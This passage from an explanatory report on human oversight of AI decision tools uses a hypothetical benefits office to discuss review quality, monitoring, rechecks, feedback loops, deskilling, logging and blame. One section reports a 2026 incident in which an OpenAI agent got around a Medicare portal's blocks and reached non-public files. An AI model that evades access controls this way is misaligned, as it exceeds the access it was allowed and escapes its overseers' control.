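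This overlaps with Green's position, since he also wants evidence before an agency adopts a system. The two positions differ more over what to do when that evidence is missing. Green's claim that the rules legitimise bad systems is also hard to test. If lawmakers repealed the rules, some agencies might stop using faulty tools, but others might keep using them without human reviewers.

Another reply is that accuracy is not the only purpose of review. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside freedom from discrimination. A claimant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital needs to explain this to someone who can act on it, and experiments on error rates don't measure the value of that conversation. This is a good argument for giving claimants a person they can reach, but a much weaker one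 for having a back-office reviewer who never speaks to them.

### Telling real review from nominal review

The rate at which reviewers overrule the system, which many organisations would measure first, doesn't show by itself how well they catch its mistakes. Suppose a caseworker changes 2 of 100 draft refusals, an override rate of 2%. A second reader then reviews the same cases without seeing the drafts. If the second reader finds that only those 2 drafts were wrong, the caseworker caught every mistake. If the second reader finds that 12 were wrong, including those 2, the caseworker caught one in six, with the same override rate.

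The office can check the following points from its own records and a few conversations with staff. A sign in the last column should prompt a closer look, but passing every check would not prove that the office complies with any particular law.

| Question | Sign of real review | Sign of nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a refusal if the reviewer is away? | It waits | It goes out anyway |
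| What does she see? | The whole file, including anything the claimant has added | The score and a draft letter |
| Can she change the result? | Yes, on her own authority | Only with permission, or at the cost of missing a target |
| How long does she have? | Long enough to read the file | Less time than reading it takes |
| How many of the system's mistakes does she catch? | The office tests this with known errors | Nobody knows, but she has completed the training |
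| Who looks for unfair patterns? | A named manager, with figures for each group | Each reviewer, one claim at a time |
| Whom can the claimant contact? | Someone who can reopen the decision | Someone who can only repeat it |

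## Watching the system in use and assigning responsibility

A tool that passes every test before launch can still get worse, because the benefit rules, the claimants, the staff and the model all change. In 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after launch, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combined the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. It found broad agreement that organisations need to monitor their systems, but few established methods for doing so.

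The six kinds of monitoring they describe cover whether the system still works as intended, stays available, is secure, and complies with the law, as well as how people interact with it and its wider effects on people. Interaction with people took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, so researchers may be neglecting it.

### What to watch

Some workshop participants did not know what to do once someone had spotted an anomaly. The benefits office can avoid this problem by deciding before launch who watches what and how they will respond to an anomaly. Suppose the office has adopted routing, so the tool sets the rate of rent support on 600 claims a week and caseworkers set it on the other 400. Together they get 16% of decisions wrong. The triggers in this table are invented.

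| What to watch | Who watches it | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: types of claim, missing fields, how many claims go to caseworkers | A caseworker and the provider's engineer | The number going to caseworkers falls by a quarter in a week | Run the tool on old claims with known outcomes |
| Errors | A senior caseworker who rechecks random claims | 43 or more wrong decisions in 200 | Find out which type of claim went wrong, and pause the tool on that type |
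| Overrides | The team manager | The rate rises or falls by a third in a month | Compare it with the recheck |
| Complaints and appeals | The complaints officer | Three successful appeals with the same cause | Find and reopen every similar claim |
| Differences between groups | An analyst who reports to the head of the office | Wrong decisions are twice as common in one group | Send that group's claims to caseworkers |

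Changes in the inputs can give the earliest warning, because the office can see that more claims include handwritten letters before it knows whether the tool is misreading them. Complaints come later and are an unrepresentative sample of the errors, because people who receive too much money seldom complain and those who struggle with forms may not appeal.

The provider and the office each see only part of the problem. The provider may notice the same fault in several offices, but it won't know how caseworkers use the tool unless the office tells it. The office may not know either, because staff may be using AI services on personal devices, which workshop participants also worried about.

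Stopping the tool entirely would send caseworkers another 600 claims a week, more than they could handle. The office therefore needs smaller steps to take first, such as pausing the tool on one type of claim or going back to the previous version.

### How many claims to recheck

Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable correct answers as a barrier to monitoring. The office can produce its own answers with a blind recheck, in which a senior caseworker draws claims at random each week and works out the right rate of support without seeing the original decision.

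Suppose the error rate rises from 16% to 22%, which means 60 more wrong decisions a week. The result of a recheck also varies by luck, and the standard error measures how much:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the usual error rate and n is the number of claims in the sample. For 200 claims and an error rate of 16%, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. A rise of six points is 2.3 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. For 50 claims, the standard error is 5.2 points, so the same rise is only 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one week in six.

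| | 50 claims a week | 200 claims a week |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions expected at 16% | 8 | 32 |
| Wrong decisions expected at 22% | 11 | 44 |
| Alarm, about two standard errors above 16% | 14 or more | 43 or more |
| Chance of an alarm in any one week at 22% | About 20% | About 60% |
| Average wait for the first alarm | About 5 weeks | Under 2 weeks |
| Reading time at 10 minutes a claim | 8 hours | 33 hours |

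Either recheck would raise about one false alarm a year. On average, the office would make about 300 extra wrong decisions before the alarm with the smaller recheck and about 100 with the larger one. NIST (2026) lists how often to monitor as an open question. This office has to decide whether avoiding about 200 wrong decisions each time the error rate jumps is worth 25 more hours of reading every week. If it can't spare the hours, it can combine four weeks of the smaller recheck, which gives the same precision as one week of the larger one but takes a month.

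Breaking the results down by group can reveal a problem sooner. Suppose all 60 extra mistakes affect the 200 weekly claimants with irregular incomes, so their error rate rises from 16% to 46%. A recheck of 200 claims would include about 40 of theirs, and the rise would be more than five standard errors. But an office that checks 20 groups every week will often see an alarming figure by chance. It should choose a few groups in advance and, before acting on a surprising result, recheck more claims from that group.

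### Why the override rate is a poor alarm

Software can count overrides without anyone rereading a claim. But the count doesn't show how many mistakes caseworkers miss, so it can stay the same while decisions get worse. Suppose the tool drafts 100 refusals, of which 10 are wrong. Caseworkers correct 8 of those and mistakenly change 2 correct ones. The override rate is 10%, and 4 decisions are still wrong after review.

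Then the benefit rules change and 20 of the tool's drafts are wrong. The caseworkers, who are now busier, still correct 8 of them and mistakenly change 2 correct drafts. The override rate is still 10%, but 14 of the final decisions are wrong.

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the tool may have improved or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. The office can tell which has happened only from the recheck. The override rate also leaves out the 600 claims that the tool decides alone.

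Workshop participants mentioned two traps that apply here. One is the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to find. The other is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are under pressure to meet a target for it. If the head of payments demanded an override rate of at least 5%, caseworkers could reach it by changing trivial details.

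### When decisions become training data

Retraining the tool on recent claims to keep it accurate can create a feedback loop, in which the tool's decisions shape the data for its next version. The original tool flags 100 claims a week and misses about 20 that contain an error. The office pays those 20 without reading them, so its files show them as correct. After a year, the files contain about 1,040 faulty claims marked as correct. If many of them come from lodgers, the next version will learn to treat lodgers' claims as safe and flag fewer of them.

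A feedback loop can also concentrate suspicion on the same people. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug users lived all over the city, but police had recorded most drug crime in a few largely non-white and poorer neighbourhoods, and the algorithm would have sent officers back there. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find more crime wherever they went, and added those finds to the data, the algorithm predicted crime in the same places with even greater confidence.

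The study used real police records but simulated the patrols, so it can't show how much harm such a loop has done. A loop also formed in a working system when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings of ChatGPT's own answers.

The benefits office can weaken the loop by recording unread claims as "unknown" instead of "correct". If it reads a random 50 of the 900 unflagged claims each week, it can give each one a weight of 18 in training so that they represent all 900. The people who label these claims should not see the tool's answer before they decide, or the next version will partly learn to reproduce the current one's answers.

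### Losing skills

The recheck depends on people who can judge a claim without the tool, and using the tool may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

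This study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients differed before and after. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired afterwards.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something and paid less attention when it was off. Patients would be worse off either way, but the remedies differ. Practice can restore a lost skill, while a doctor who has stopped looking carefully may need a reminder or a second reader.

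A later experiment assigned people at random but studied learning a skill rather than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with access to an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and they weren't significantly faster at the coding tasks. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

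New caseworkers may face this problem more than experienced ones. A recruit who has read only flagged claims, most of them faulty, may never learn what an unusual but correct claim looks like.

One remedy is to change what the AI provides. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with one that gave hints instead of answers, or with no chatbot, and then all took an exam without one. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised with none. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better than students who had practised without a chatbot.

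Another safeguard is regular practice without the machine. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. In a simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues the following year, airline pilots' physical control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but many struggled with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the usual display. This suggests that practice should include the mental tasks. For caseworkers, that means working out a whole claim, not just typing in figures by hand.

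There is little evidence on how much practice people in offices or hospitals need. But caseworkers at the benefits office could take turns at the blind recheck to practice on ordinary claims. If ten people shared the 200 weekly claims, each would read 20. A senior caseworker could independently decide some of the same claims, and the office could compare the results to see whether anyone's accuracy without the tool was falling.

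### Logs and the Medicare incident

To find the cause of a rise in errors, the office needs a log that records, for each claim, which version of the tool scored it, what data the tool used, and whether the caseworker saw the tool's answer before deciding. Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered across systems and may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent.

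A draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026. It belongs to the same series as prEN 18229-3, the draft on human oversight, and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It has separate clauses on events that help to analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that help the provider or deployer monitor the system. It also covers storage, privacy and the continual reassessment of what to log. Reassessment is important because nobody can foresee every kind of failure.

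Under the AI Act, deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The benefits office should keep them longer if a claimant can still appeal after that.

An incident in Australia shows that logs do not help until someone reads them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around the blocks, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). The portal held aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

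Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The access took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past agent runs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that a separate July incident, involving unauthorised access to the AI platform Hugging Face, partly prompted the review.

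Another 29 days passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of an inbox for tip-offs from the public. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. He said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it is better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, which means the agency's own monitoring had failed too.

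OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reading the logs afterwards, using its models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Checking a sample of runs each week might have caught some incidents sooner, though a single bad run among billions would be easy to miss. An alarm for agents that keep trying after a website has refused them access would probably have worked better.

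In November, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was that agencies consider reforming criminal law, and the review suggested an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion.

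Without waiting for a new law, the benefits office could use its contract to require the provider to report a suspected incident within 24 hours, even if the cause is still unknown. The office would also need someone to read these reports at weekends, and its own alarms in case the provider misses an incident.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person closest to it is often the easiest to blame. M. C. Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that a person with limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system at their expense.

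One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but others had designed the automation and their training.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits Elish's description. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The car's operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She could have watched the road, so it is hard to call her merely a scapegoat, but she had not made Uber's decisions about braking and staffing.

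Experiments offer some support for Elish's idea. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than the human driver. People are therefore willing to blame a machine, but a human mistake can draw attention away from the machine's.

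In the Medicare incident, more than 80 days had passed before the email arrived, though someone could have blamed the staff who then didn't see it for a day and a half.

The benefits office can match responsibility with authority by asking who could have prevented each kind of failure, and then making sure that person has the means to prevent it.

| Failure | Who answers for it | What that person needs |
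|---|---|---|
| A caseworker refuses a claim although the file clearly supports it | The caseworker | The whole file, time to read it, and power to overrule the tool |
| Caseworkers approve letters unread because their targets leave two minutes for each | The head of the office | Control of targets and staffing |
| The error rate rises to 22% and nobody notices for two months | The head of payments | Staff for the recheck, and power to pause the tool |
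| An update makes the tool misread a form | The provider | Tests on that form, and prompt reports from the office |
| Claimants hear about a known fault months later | The legal officer | Access to incident reports, and power to notify claimants without the provider's consent |

Gaube and colleagues stress that organisations have to assign oversight explicitly, because it does not arise by itself. They also suggest a compliance officer could monitor communication between front-line staff and developers. In the benefits office, the officer could check that someone at the provider replies when a caseworker reports a misread form.

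Written duties can also create a new crumple zone. If the head of payments asks for enough staff to recheck 200 claims a week and the head of the office allows only enough for 50, it isn't fair to put all the blame on her when a problem is noticed late. The office should record her request, the refusal and the reason for it, and the person who refused should answer for the added delay in noticing problems.
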